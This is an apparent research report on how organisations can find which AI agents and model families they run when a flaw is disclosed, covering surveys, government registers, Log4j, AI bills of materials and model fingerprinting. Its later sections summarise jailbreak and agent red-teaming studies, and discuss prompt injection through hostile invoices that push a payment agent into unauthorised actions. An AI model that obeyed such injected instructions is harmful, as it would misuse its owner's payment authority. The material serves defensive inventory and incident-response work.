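Token Security, which sells software for discovering AI agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results, which limits a sponsor's influence over the answers, but a sponsor can still ask questions likely to reveal a gap.

A headline can also overstate what a survey found. Salt asked whether an agent had taken an action that the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", and 49.8% confirmed or suspected that one had. Salt's page presents this as half of organisations having had an AI do something they did not authorise. But the figure could include agents that opened an unexpected file and suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

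Snyk's scans found about three AI components for every model, counting the models themselves along with parts such as databases and agent frameworks. Its claim that companies are blind to two-thirds of their AI seems to assume that security teams know about the models and nothing else. Snyk calls the study independent, although its own scanner produced the data.

Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance show the effect of wording and recruitment. In its survey for Token, 65% reported an incident related to an AI agent in the past year, compared with 47% in its survey for the security company Zenity. Zenity gives its sample as 445 people, about the same size as Token's. With random samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6.5 points, so most of the 18-point gap must come from who took part or how they understood the question. A survey of 919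 people by Gravitee, another software company, put the figure at 88%, according to OODA Loop.

No respondent to the Token survey reported an incident without a material effect on the business. This is odd, because some incidents are surely harmless. Respondents may have counted only the serious ones, or the list of answers may have led them to name some damage.

People also disagree about what an agent is. The Cloud Security Alliance says the agent counts in another of its surveys, run with the identity company Strata, reflect confusion over the definition of an autonomous agent. Such confusion may explain a difference between Salt's survey and Nudge's measurements. In Salt's survey, 86% of organisations used at least one agent and 60% ran more than ten, so about 70% of those with any agents had more than ten. Nudge found more than ten in only 44% of such organisations. If staff were just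 unaware of some agents, the survey figure should be the lower one. Salt's respondents may work at companies that use agents more, or they may have counted agents that engineers built on platforms Nudge doesn't cover.

Survey answers and detections also differ for MCP servers. A third of Salt's respondents had found an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, and 54.3% had found or suspected one. Yet Salt detected MCP infrastructure, authorised or not, in only 21.6% of its customers' environments in August. The respondents may work at different sorts of companies from Salt's customers, some of their suspicions may be wrong, or Salt's software may miss many of the servers. It could easily miss a server running on a developer's own laptop.

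Reco also examined 500 published MCP servers, which are software that a developer could install, and found that 62% could run commands, access files and send data over the internet. News reports can blur the terms further. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) applies this figure to "agents", while TechRadar applies it to "agent tools". The figure indicates what authority an agent might gain from such a server, but not how many agents inside companies have that authority.

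Two outside sources broadly support the vendors. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026), which comments on an earlier Salt survey, says that most of the research the analyst firm sees or conducts finds a gap between the deployment of agents and the security around them. The firm questioned Salt's finding that only 39% of boards were specifically worried about agents acting without human oversight, and thought the figure should be close to 100%. The news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 108 enterprises and, according to OODA Loop, found that the most common arrangement was to monitor agents without being able to enforce limits on them, or to enforce limits without isolating the agents.

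This is weaker confirmation than it looks. Osterman was partly judging other surveys of the same kind, and if they share a bias, their agreement adds little. VentureBeat's sample is small, and its result is more about stopping agents than finding them. Still, sponsorship is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The same respondents gave much lower answers when the question became more specific, and CrowdStrike found agents at a company that had approved none. Incomplete lists are probably common, but this evidence doesn't establish what percentage of companies has one.

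### Figures for a single model family

Almost none of this evidence concerns one model family. The survey questions are about "AI", "agents" or "language models" in general. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) recommends that organisations be able to say where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. These three questions are close to the chief executive's, but a company could answer them all and still not know which of its agents run on Claude.

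The studies that distinguish between developers mostly measure whether each one's models are present. Snyk found that OpenAI accounted for 35% of the model occurrences in its customers' code, down from 44% in its January report, and Anthropic for 11%, up from 4%. The January report covered just over 500 organisations and the new one covered more than 3,000 accounts, so some of the change may come from the larger sample. An occurrence in an abandoned experiment seems to count as much as one in a program that pays suppliers. Anthropic's 11% is compatible with Nudge's 94.5%, because a company's code can contain a hundred references to models, with only a few to Claude.

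Executives may also be unaware of some of the AI presence that measurements detect. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies, and 78% said they used OpenAI's models. Nudge found OpenAI at 96.9% of its customers. The samples differ, but executives would probably report what their company had chosen to use, while Nudge also counts what employees chose for themselves.

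Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much agents do. On an average day at companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers started Claude Code 6.45 times per machine and OpenAI's Codex 2.15 times. Choosing companies with many Claude Code users probably favours Claude Code in this comparison. The report argues that a tool with fewer users can still account for most of a company's agent activity. But a launch to fix a typing error counts the same as a launch to change the payment system.

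Nudge may already have some of the missing data. It says its software records what each agent can do and what it is connected to. Claude Managed Agents is one of the platforms where Nudge commonly finds agents, and its name identifies the model family, so Nudge could publish how many of those agents can send messages or change records. For an agent built in Zapier or Atlassian Rovo, someone would first have to find out which model it uses.

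## What audits show about registers that organisations are required to keep

A legal duty to keep a list of AI uses might help if such lists are incomplete partly because nobody has asked for them. US federal agencies must list their uses of AI under an executive order of December 2020 and a later law, and financial firms in the EU must keep a register of their technology suppliers. Official auditors and supervisors, who have no product to sell, have checked both. An official review of the 2021 Log4j flaw adds evidence on what happens when thousands of organisations have to find one component at short notice.

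### What US agencies have to list

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the rules for the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) covers AI uses at every stage from development to retirement, as well as AI embedded in other software, which companies' own lists often miss. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research.

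Agencies describe most uses individually, but OMB lets them report 20 common uses once for the whole agency. These include sorting email, drafting documents, generating code and managing security controls. OMB considers it impractical to report every instance of off-the-shelf AI separately. This is reasonable for a public list, because few readers would want a separate entry for every office that uses AI to summarise reports.

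OMB grouped the common uses by purpose, so a harmless deployment and a dangerous one can appear on the same line. This would make the register less helpful when someone reported a flaw. If the hypothetical manufacturer followed the same rules, it could probably report three of its six riskiest deployments this way: the security tool, the coding assistant and the lawyers' Copilot.

Agencies must still describe a common use individually if it is "high-impact", which depends on whether the AI is the principal basis for certain decisions or actions. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said many agencies had argued that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". The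 category replaced two earlier ones for uses that affect people's rights or safety, so an AI agent that pays suppliers might not qualify.

### How complete the inventories are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories of AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave full information for every use they listed, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required details, such as the stage of development, and two listed uses that they later decided weren't AI.

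These findings mostly concern uses that agencies had already listed. An auditor can easily spot an empty field in an existing entry, but a use that nobody reported has no entry to check.

Sometimes an outsider notices that an organisation hasn't reported its AI uses. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency had an internal inventory in 2024 but didn't publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. In 2024, Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency hadn't reported certain uses when officials had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes.

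Reported AI use has grown a great deal since 2022, but it is hard to tell how much of the growth is new AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. NASA's inventory went from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use hadn't changed much, and that it was now reporting research and development uses it had previously left out. A search of NASA's 2024 inventory for a flawed model would therefore have covered only a small fraction of the agency's AI.

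An annual inventory also goes out of date. At 11 agencies, the number of reported generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). If actual use grew that much, at a constant percentage rate, a list would cover only about a third of uses six months later. If some of the increase came from better reporting, as it did at NASA, the list went out of date more slowly but was less complete to begin with.

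### Whether the inventories name the model

OMB's form has fields for the vendor's name and the name of the system that the agency has authorised, but none for the model. Some agencies mention a model anyway. GovExec found Claude 25 times in the 2025 inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, and Microsoft's Copilot in 102 uses.

Agencies had already published their inventories when President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products, so the 25 mentions were a place to start. But one mention might cover a single team or a whole department, so the mentions weren't a count of deployments. An agency could also have listed a product such as Copilot without saying which developer's models it used.

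The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) contains only commercial products. It lists "M365 Copilot" for sorting email and drafting documents, and estimates between 1 and 100 licences or users for each use. Someone looking for GPT could at least learn from it which supplier to ask.

*The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a private website's copy of the data for high-impact uses, shows a vendor for only 115 of 445 uses, or 26%. Some of the blanks are probably correct, because the agency built the system itself. But some filled fields don't name a vendor either. The FBI entered "AI Service Provider" four times, and Savannah River National Laboratory entered Python, a programming language, for an environmental monitoring system. The Drug Enforcement Administration wrote "OpenAI" and Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote "Open AI", so a simple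 search for one would miss the other.

These systems show how the vendor field works when one supplier's technology is in many products, though most of them aren't language models. At least nine entries mention NEC, a Japanese company that makes face-recognition software. US Customs and Border Protection lists NEC for identity checks that travellers start themselves. For checks that officers start, it lists Apple, Samsung and Logitech, the suppliers of the mobile devices and cameras. That entry doesn't include the supplier of the algorithm that compares the faces. If researchers found a flaw in NEC's algorithm, a search for "NEC" would miss this system even if it used that algorithm.

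Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave a much better answer for its Mobile Fortify system, writing that it accesses NEC's technology through Customs and Border Protection and has no direct contract with NEC. From this answer, a searcher can learn where the technology is and who can cut off access to it.

### The EU's register of technology suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For each contract, the firm records the supplier, the type of service and the business function it supports. If that function is critical or important, the firm also records how hard the supplier would be to replace and what would happen if the service stopped. These last fields would be very useful to someone deciding what to switch off, and the US inventory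 has no equivalent fields.

The register can also cover subcontractors. A firm gives its direct supplier rank one, that supplier's subcontractor rank two, and so on. But it has to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions, and only those the service really depends on. If a bank's lawyers use Copilot for work the bank doesn't consider critical, the register doesn't have to list any supplier beyond Microsoft.

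Suppose the bank's payment software calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The register should list the software company and probably AWS. It is less clear that Anthropic would appear, because the register is organised around services. AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock, so Anthropic may not be providing a service to the bank's supplier. A flaw in Claude's behaviour would affect the bank whoever operated the servers.

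In 2024, the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and financial markets, ran a voluntary trial of the reporting process. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks. That pass rate overstates how poor the registers were, because about half of the rest failed fewer than five checks. Even a register with a 97.7% chance of passing each check independently would pass all 116 less than 7% of the time.

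Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* reports that 86% of the errors were missing mandatory information. The authorities had expected this because they had asked firms only for their best efforts. Linklaters expected stricter checks in the official rounds, which should reduce the number of empty fields. But a register can have every field filled in correctly and still omit entire contracts.

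Supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the EU's financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. This may be because banks mostly reach models through cloud platforms, in which case the registers would show dependence on the platform but not on the model. The registers' standard list of service types also has no category for AI models, so a firm would probably enter one as a cloud service.

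In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers and said authorities lacked good data for monitoring it.

### Why organisations could not find Log4j

Log4j is a free software library that Java programs use to log events. A flaw made public in December 2021 let an attacker who could get certain text into the log make the machine run commands. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) explains why so many organisations had trouble finding Log4j.

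The Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, had no list of users because anyone could download the library without telling them. Developers had built it into thousands of other software packages, and other developers had built those packages into products. A company might buy a payroll program that contained a reporting tool that contained Log4j. Its list of installed software would show the payroll program, but common scanning methods often missed the library inside. Estimates of how many projects used Log4j differ widely, presumably because they count different things. The Board cites almost 7,000 open-source projects, while *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives a figure of more than 10 million software projects.

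Apache released a fix on 10 December, but researchers soon found more flaws, and Apache had released three more upgrades by 28 December. A team that had upgraded every copy on the first day might have had to go back to them over Christmas, which would have been much easier if it had recorded where they were.

One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response to Log4j, which is about 18 people working for a full year at 1,800 hours each. That total includes searching, upgrading and other work, and the Board doesn't give separate figures. The Board says that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j, and that few could respond that well.

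Israel's national cyber agency was one of the better cases. It combined scan results, an existing database of system configurations and data from internet providers. The agency said it had closed the vulnerability relatively quickly, and credited the staff it had assigned to critical infrastructure. The records probably helped, but staff also had to be available to use them.

The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components of a program. None reported having used one to find Log4j, although SBOMs should have been ideal for this search. Field descriptions varied between lists, and version information was often missing, so the lists were hard to process automatically. This is weak evidence against SBOMs in general, because they were still new, as the AI-BOM is now. Zhang and colleagues note that the executive order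 requiring SBOMs for software sold to US agencies dated from May 2021, only seven months earlier.

The Board found less damage than it had expected, and no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But it couldn't be sure how much damage there had been, because many organisations didn't collect information on attacks that used Log4j and most reporting was voluntary. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that organisations can cope with incomplete lists. The Board also expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

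### Looking for a model instead of a library

Log4j at least consisted of files. A patient team could look inside every package on every disk, and some engineers protected their systems by deleting a single file, JndiLookup.class, from the library. A model that a company calls over the internet leaves no such file. Its traces are the requests in network and cloud logs and the lines of code that send them. If the help-desk supplier calls the model from its own servers, there may be nothing to find on the customer's systems at all. (Open-weight models are the exception. A company that runs one has its files and can search for them much as it would for a library.)

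In other ways, a hosted model should be easier to deal with. Its developer has accounts for its direct customers and can warn them, which Apache couldn't do. The developer can also withdraw a version from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so no forgotten copy keeps running for ten years. A company can block the developer's web addresses on its own network, which stops direct calls even from programs it has never listed. Some organisations did something similar for Log4j by filtering outgoing traffic from vulnerable systems.

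A public list of products, like the one compiled for Log4j, would also work well for AI models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) worked with researchers and suppliers to list products that contained the Log4j library, so a customer could look up its payroll program instead of writing to the supplier and waiting. A help-desk company with a thousand customers could answer once instead of a thousand times. A list of the models inside products would need more frequent updates, because a supplier can change models without shipping a new version of its software.

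### The missing fields

None of these records could answer all four parts of the chief executive's question, even if every organisation had filled them in perfectly.

| Record | Where is the family present? | Which version? | Which identity? | What authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI inventory | In part, from vendor and system names; no model field | No field | No field for the account | No field for permissions; the purpose and outputs give hints |
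| EU register of technology suppliers | In part, from suppliers and some subcontractors; no model field | No field | No field for the account | No field for permissions; the business function gives a hint |
| Software bill of materials, as used for Log4j | Yes, for a library, if the supplier lists it | Yes, though often missing in 2021 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The information in the last row was enough to respond to Log4j, because a team could start upgrading once it knew where the library was and which version it had. There may be no upgrade that fixes a flaw in a model's behaviour, so the team also needs to know each deployment's identity and authority.

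OMB and the EU could each add a field for the model fairly easily. A version field would be harder to keep accurate, especially for deployments that use a router. Listing which log records the version would probably be better.

A public list of the accounts that can release payments would help attackers. Even in a private register, a copy of an agent's permissions would be wrong as soon as someone changed them in the accounting system. The register only needs an identifier that also appears in the systems that hold the current permissions.

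The EU register already has a reference number for each contract, and OMB requires an ID for each AI use. If the manufacturer put a similar ID in its cloud labels and in the description of each agent's account, an engineer could trace a register entry to the model and its permissions. This works only if people maintain the IDs, and according to FedScoop, some federal agencies don't.

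## Technical tests: listing models, identifying them, and checking whether flaws are shared

Unlike the US inventory and the EU register, an AI bill of materials has a field for the model, and software can fill in much of the bill automatically. If a supplier doesn't provide one, a customer can try to identify the model from its answers. Once a company knows which models it has, it must still judge whether a flaw found in one version is likely to affect the others. Researchers have tested parts of all three tasks, usually in simpler settings than a large company.

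### What the two main formats record

Most AI-BOM tools produce lists in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a software-security community, and the standards body Ecma International adopted version 1.7 in December 2025. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, an open standard covering software, AI models, datasets, licences and security vulnerabilities (SPDX, 2024).

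Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) separates components, which can include software, hardware and machine-learning models, from services, which are the external interfaces that a program may call. A CycloneDX list can also show which components depend on which services.

If a component is a model, the list can include a model card describing the model's task, design, training data, inputs and outputs. The list can also name the models it was built from. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model with base-phoneme-model, version 0.9.0, as an ancestor. If someone found a flaw in that ancestor, a company could search its lists for every model built on it.

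A rented model fits this structure less well. The hypothetical manufacturer's finance agent calls Claude over the internet, so Claude is a service. A service entry can give the address, the authentication requirements, and the kinds of data that flow in each direction, but it can't have a model card. Only components of the machine-learning type may have one, a rule repeated in the documentation of SBoM, a software library for writing CycloneDX lists. One team might therefore list Claude as a service, another as a component, and a third as both, so a search would have to cover both kinds of entry.

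SPDX has a similar problem. According to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a third-party guide, an entry for an AI package must have a supplier, a version, a purpose, a release time and a download location. Customers can't download Claude, so whoever fills in the last field has to enter something else. Version 3.1 may help because it extends the format to services and operations. SPDX (2026) released a draft in January 2026 and warned that some features might change. SPDX's description of the services part covers the security of customers' data, the provider's infrastructure and compliance with regulations.

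A list can follow either format and still be wrong. Ecma's standard provides no way to check that a list is accurate or complete. It does let whoever compiles the list mark parts of it as complete, incomplete or unknown, which would help someone searching in a hurry. SPDX's *AI* gives the AI section of SPDX 3.0.1 two conformance rules of its own, both about licences.

### Why the formats say little about authority

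An AI-BOM for the finance agent could show that the agent calls Claude and the accounting system, and that invoice data goes to Claude. Most of the manufacturer's records show less than this. But CycloneDX has no dedicated field for the account the agent uses in the accounting system, or for the role that lets it release payments of up to €10,000.

In SPDX, two optional fields come closer. One, *autonomyType*, records whether the system can act without human involvement. The answer would be yes for both the finance agent and a program that sorts email into folders. The other, *informationAboutApplication*, is a free-text description of how the software uses the model. SPDX suggests including the tasks or decisions the model performs and any outside services it works with. A careful engineer could write "releases supplier payments" there, but a search for "pay" would miss an entry reading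 "settles invoices".

A company can add the missing information itself. CycloneDX accepts extra properties, each with a name and a value, for data that Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* doesn't officially support. The manufacturer could use one for the ID that links its register to the agent's account. Other companies' software couldn't interpret the property unless the companies had agreed on a name for it. CycloneDX has reserved groups of names for models, tokenizers and prompts, but not for accounts or permissions.

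The designers left permissions out because they wanted to describe what a product consists of, and because a supplier doesn't know what access each customer will give the product. CycloneDX has announced a version 2.0 with room for threat models and risk ratings. These could record that someone had considered the danger of a payment agent, but the agent's current permissions would still be in the accounting system.

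Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, criticise both formats for recording only static dependencies and not checking what is running. They propose an alternative format in which each dataset, program and set of model weights has a signed hash, which can be used to detect changes to the file. This would help a company that trains or hosts its own models, but the manufacturer couldn't use it to check Claude because Anthropic holds the files.

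### How complete the lists are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report the largest measurement of AI-BOMs so far in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an OWASP generator that reads the model's public page and writes a CycloneDX list.

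The generator scores each list out of 100, with 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic facts about the model, 30 for the model card, and 10 for links to outside material. It deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.31 and scores ranged from 46.60 to 68.70, so even the best list had large gaps.

| Field | Share of the 97,940 lists that have it |
|---|---|
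| Model name | 100% |
| Version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Autonomy type | 0% |

The study shows how well publishers document a model that someone has already found. It doesn't test whether software can find the models in a company's products, because the researchers gave the generator the model's identifier. The score of 54 may seem too pessimistic for someone looking for a flawed model, who mainly needs its name and version, but a generator that starts from the identifier would be expected to report the name.

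The presence of a field is also weak evidence of its quality. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Some version fields may also hold only placeholders, since the researchers checked only that the fields were present.

The zeros probably result more from the generator's limits than from publishers' omissions. Among almost 98,000 models, at least a few publishers must have described the intended use, so a tool that finds none is probably failing to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. But publishers' habits clearly matter too. Technical limitations were on record for 49% of models with both a research paper and declared datasets, compared with 7% of those with neither.

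The researchers caution that their results may not apply to private or restricted models. A model such as Claude, which customers can only rent, has no public repository for the generator to read. Anthropic could publish an AI-BOM itself, which would give the manufacturer a reliable description of the model, but the manufacturer would still need the help-desk supplier to disclose that its product used Claude.

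### What generators achieved in their own tests

Some tools start from a project's code and training records instead of a public model page. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes settings and test results from MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments, and uses a language model to summarise code and documentation. If one source has no value for a field, the tool tries the next.

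They tried it on eight open-source projects, and it produced 124 fields. They rated 59% of these perfect and 32% good, meaning only minor details were missing. The other 9%, about 11 fields, had substantial gaps or factual errors. Fields copied from structured records were consistently perfect, while the language model sometimes invented details or lost context in long files.

These are encouraging results from an easy test. The researchers rated their own tool's output, and they first added MLflow to each project so that there would be structured records to read. The finance agent's builders never trained a model, so they would have no training records. (They would also have to add the generator to the company's list of deployments, because it uses a language model to read the company's source code.)

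*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to produce records that a dishonest developer can't alter. A developer submits a model and data to a platform, which trains the model, hashes every file and signs the resulting list. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature later. Writing the list took under 0.4 seconds on average, compared with about 231 seconds of training in the longest test.

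The researchers report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes, but they support this with an analysis of possible threats and give no detection rate. The platform covers only training and runs only approved workflows in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. Developers can't run their own scripts on it because those could bypass the records.

A third system monitors programs as they run. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX for secure research environments, where staff analyse sensitive data. Their software intercepts a model as a program loads it, so it covers programs that fetch a model each time they start. It identifies the model by hashing its file. They report 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities. The main test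 used a cancer-prediction model in a simulated environment.

All three evaluations assume that the user has the model's files or training records. For a rented model, the generator can at best find the name that a program puts in its requests. If that name is an alias or leads to a router, it doesn't identify the model that answered.

### Recognising a model by its answers

The manufacturer has no access to the code of its help-desk product, but it can send questions to the product. Language models differ in their wording, formatting and refusals, more between families than between versions. Identifying a model from these patterns is called fingerprinting.

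A researcher asks many known models the same set of questions, several times each because the answers vary. A classifier then learns which patterns of answers belong to which model. The researcher then asks the same questions of a product whose model is unknown, and the classifier picks the closest match.

In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese reported identifying 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight questions. They designed the method to work even when a product adds its own instructions or looks up documents before answering. The models they tested are now old, and anyone using the method would need to collect fingerprints for each new release.

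A test with 95% accuracy is less reliable for checking a whole company than for checking one product. Suppose the manufacturer tests 40 bought products, of which 10 use Claude, and the test recognises Claude 95% of the time and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. On average, it will find 9.5 of the 10 and wrongly flag 1.5 others, with about a 40% chance of missing at least one product that uses Claude. These figures may somewhat overstate the errors, because a test of versions counts confusing two versions of Claude as an error even though the result still gives the right family.

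Asking the product what model it uses is even less reliable. The supplier may have configured it to give only the product's name, and a model trained on another model's output may give the other model's name.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

The manufacturer may already suspect which model a product uses, for example because the supplier says it is Claude Opus 4.8. It can then check by comparing the product's answers with answers obtained directly from Opus 4.8. This comparison is a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

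The tester puts the same prompts to both services many times and scores how similar each pair of answers is. The distance between the two sets is then:

Distance = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

When answers within each set have an average similarity of 0.6, the distance is zero if answers from different sets also average 0.6, and 0.3 if they average only 0.45. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can mix all the answers for each prompt, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions produce a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the services differ.

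Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change to a model across a range of changes, so it typically missed a change almost a quarter of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from the original models' answers.

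They could make that comparison because Meta publishes Llama's files. For Claude, the manufacturer would have to use Anthropic's service as the reference, and the answers might change if Anthropic adjusted it.

Finding that two services differ also doesn't show that a product is free of the flaw, because the test only compares the distributions of their answers. The supplier may be running a compressed copy of the model, or the same model with different settings, and the product could still have the flaw.

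Hidden instructions weaken both methods. If the supplier has instructed its help desk to discuss only orders and deliveries, the help desk may refuse most of the test questions, and its refusals may be similar whichever model it uses. The manufacturer could write test questions about deliveries instead, but it doesn't have the reference answers it would need from models with similar instructions. Fine-tuning, where a supplier trains a model further on its own examples, can also change the response patterns that a fingerprint depends on.

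If a router distributes the questions, the answers may come from several models. If it sends 5% of requests to Claude, there is a 66% chance that eight questions will all go to other models. The manufacturer would need 59 questions for a 95% chance that at least one reached Claude, and it might then have to recognise Claude from a single answer. Since a router matches models to prompts, the test questions may also go to different models from the ones that handle customers' complaints.

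*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a provider secretly replaces a model, including for a random subset of requests. It found that methods using only the text of the answers had clear limits in detecting subtle changes. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token gives stronger evidence, but many services don't disclose them.

The manufacturer should first ask the help-desk product's supplier for the model and version in writing. A fingerprint could help the manufacturer check an implausible reply or choose which of 40 suppliers to call first. A fingerprint would be weak grounds for telling the chief executive that a product doesn't contain Claude.

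### Whether other models have the same flaw

Versions in a family often share training data and methods, and sometimes an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public text. So it is reasonable to expect some shared weaknesses within families and between them.

One way to check whether models share flaws is to measure how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, using two public sets of test results and a CV-screening task. On one of the test sets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

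Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models also made similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. A company that replaces a flawed model with the best model from another developer may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Tests of attacks are more relevant than wrong exam answers to whether a model will obey instructions in an invoice, and they show that success can vary widely between versions. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attack texts on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. Counting an attack as successful if any of several texts worked, they succeeded on about 87% of harmful requests with GPT-3.5, 47% with GPT-4, 48% with the first Claude model and only 2% with Claude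 2.

These models are long out of date, so the rates no longer matter. But the gap between the two Claude models shows that a model's family name can be a poor guide to whether a particular attack will work on it. Attacks developed on one developer's models also worked on another's. The researchers suggested that the attacks worked well on GPT partly because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's output.

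A later study tested agents, which are closer to the manufacturer's problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic situations. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, including some that led to unauthorised data access or financial actions. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't consistently safer.

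Overall, about 3% of the attempts in the competition succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If a corrected version of a model followed hidden instructions in only 1% of hostile invoices, and each invoice were an independent attempt, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't treat a version as safe just because its rate is lower than another's.

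Anthropic's finding, mentioned earlier, that other models could reproduce the Fable 5 results fits this pattern, although it concerned a different ability. Whether the next flaw in Claude will also affect GPT depends on the flaw, and none of these studies gives a probability for it.

### How far to widen the search

Searching for one version is enough if there is good evidence that the cause, such as a faulty update or a damaged file, is specific to that version. The company will rarely have that evidence on the first morning, so it makes sense to start with the whole family and remove versions from the list as results come in. Adding versions later would mean searching the same systems twice.

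The developer is best placed to test the other versions. A customer can test them only if it has a safe example of the problem, and the person who reported the flaw may have withheld the details. If the manufacturer gets an example, it should test each version with the finance agent's own instructions and tools, since these affect the result.

The manufacturer would also need to make many attempts. If a version resists all 10 of 10 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks similar to those the manufacturer had tried.

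The search for prompt injection risks should cover every model, because all language models share the weakness David C described. Moving the finance agent to another family might reduce the risk but wouldn't remove it. The most urgent task is to list the agents that read text from outsiders and can pay, send or delete something, whichever model they use.

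## What each department stands to lose, and who decides

To list those agents, the hypothetical manufacturer has to ask the departments that run them, and each department has something to lose by answering. The departments also disagree about what to do once the list exists.

### What each department wants

The security team wants to quickly cut off as much as it can, but its own tool for isolating machines runs on Claude. If the team blocks Claude on the morning of the report, analysts have to read the alerts themselves, just when attackers may be trying out the flaw. Many security teams are probably in a similar position, since half of the organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey used AI agents for security or monitoring (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*).

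If the agent is stopped, finance clerks have to match supplier invoices by hand, and the company may miss due dates. Finance also worries that stopping the agent could make ordinary fraud easier. To clear a backlog, a manager might let one clerk both add suppliers and release payments for a week, a combination that finance normally forbids.

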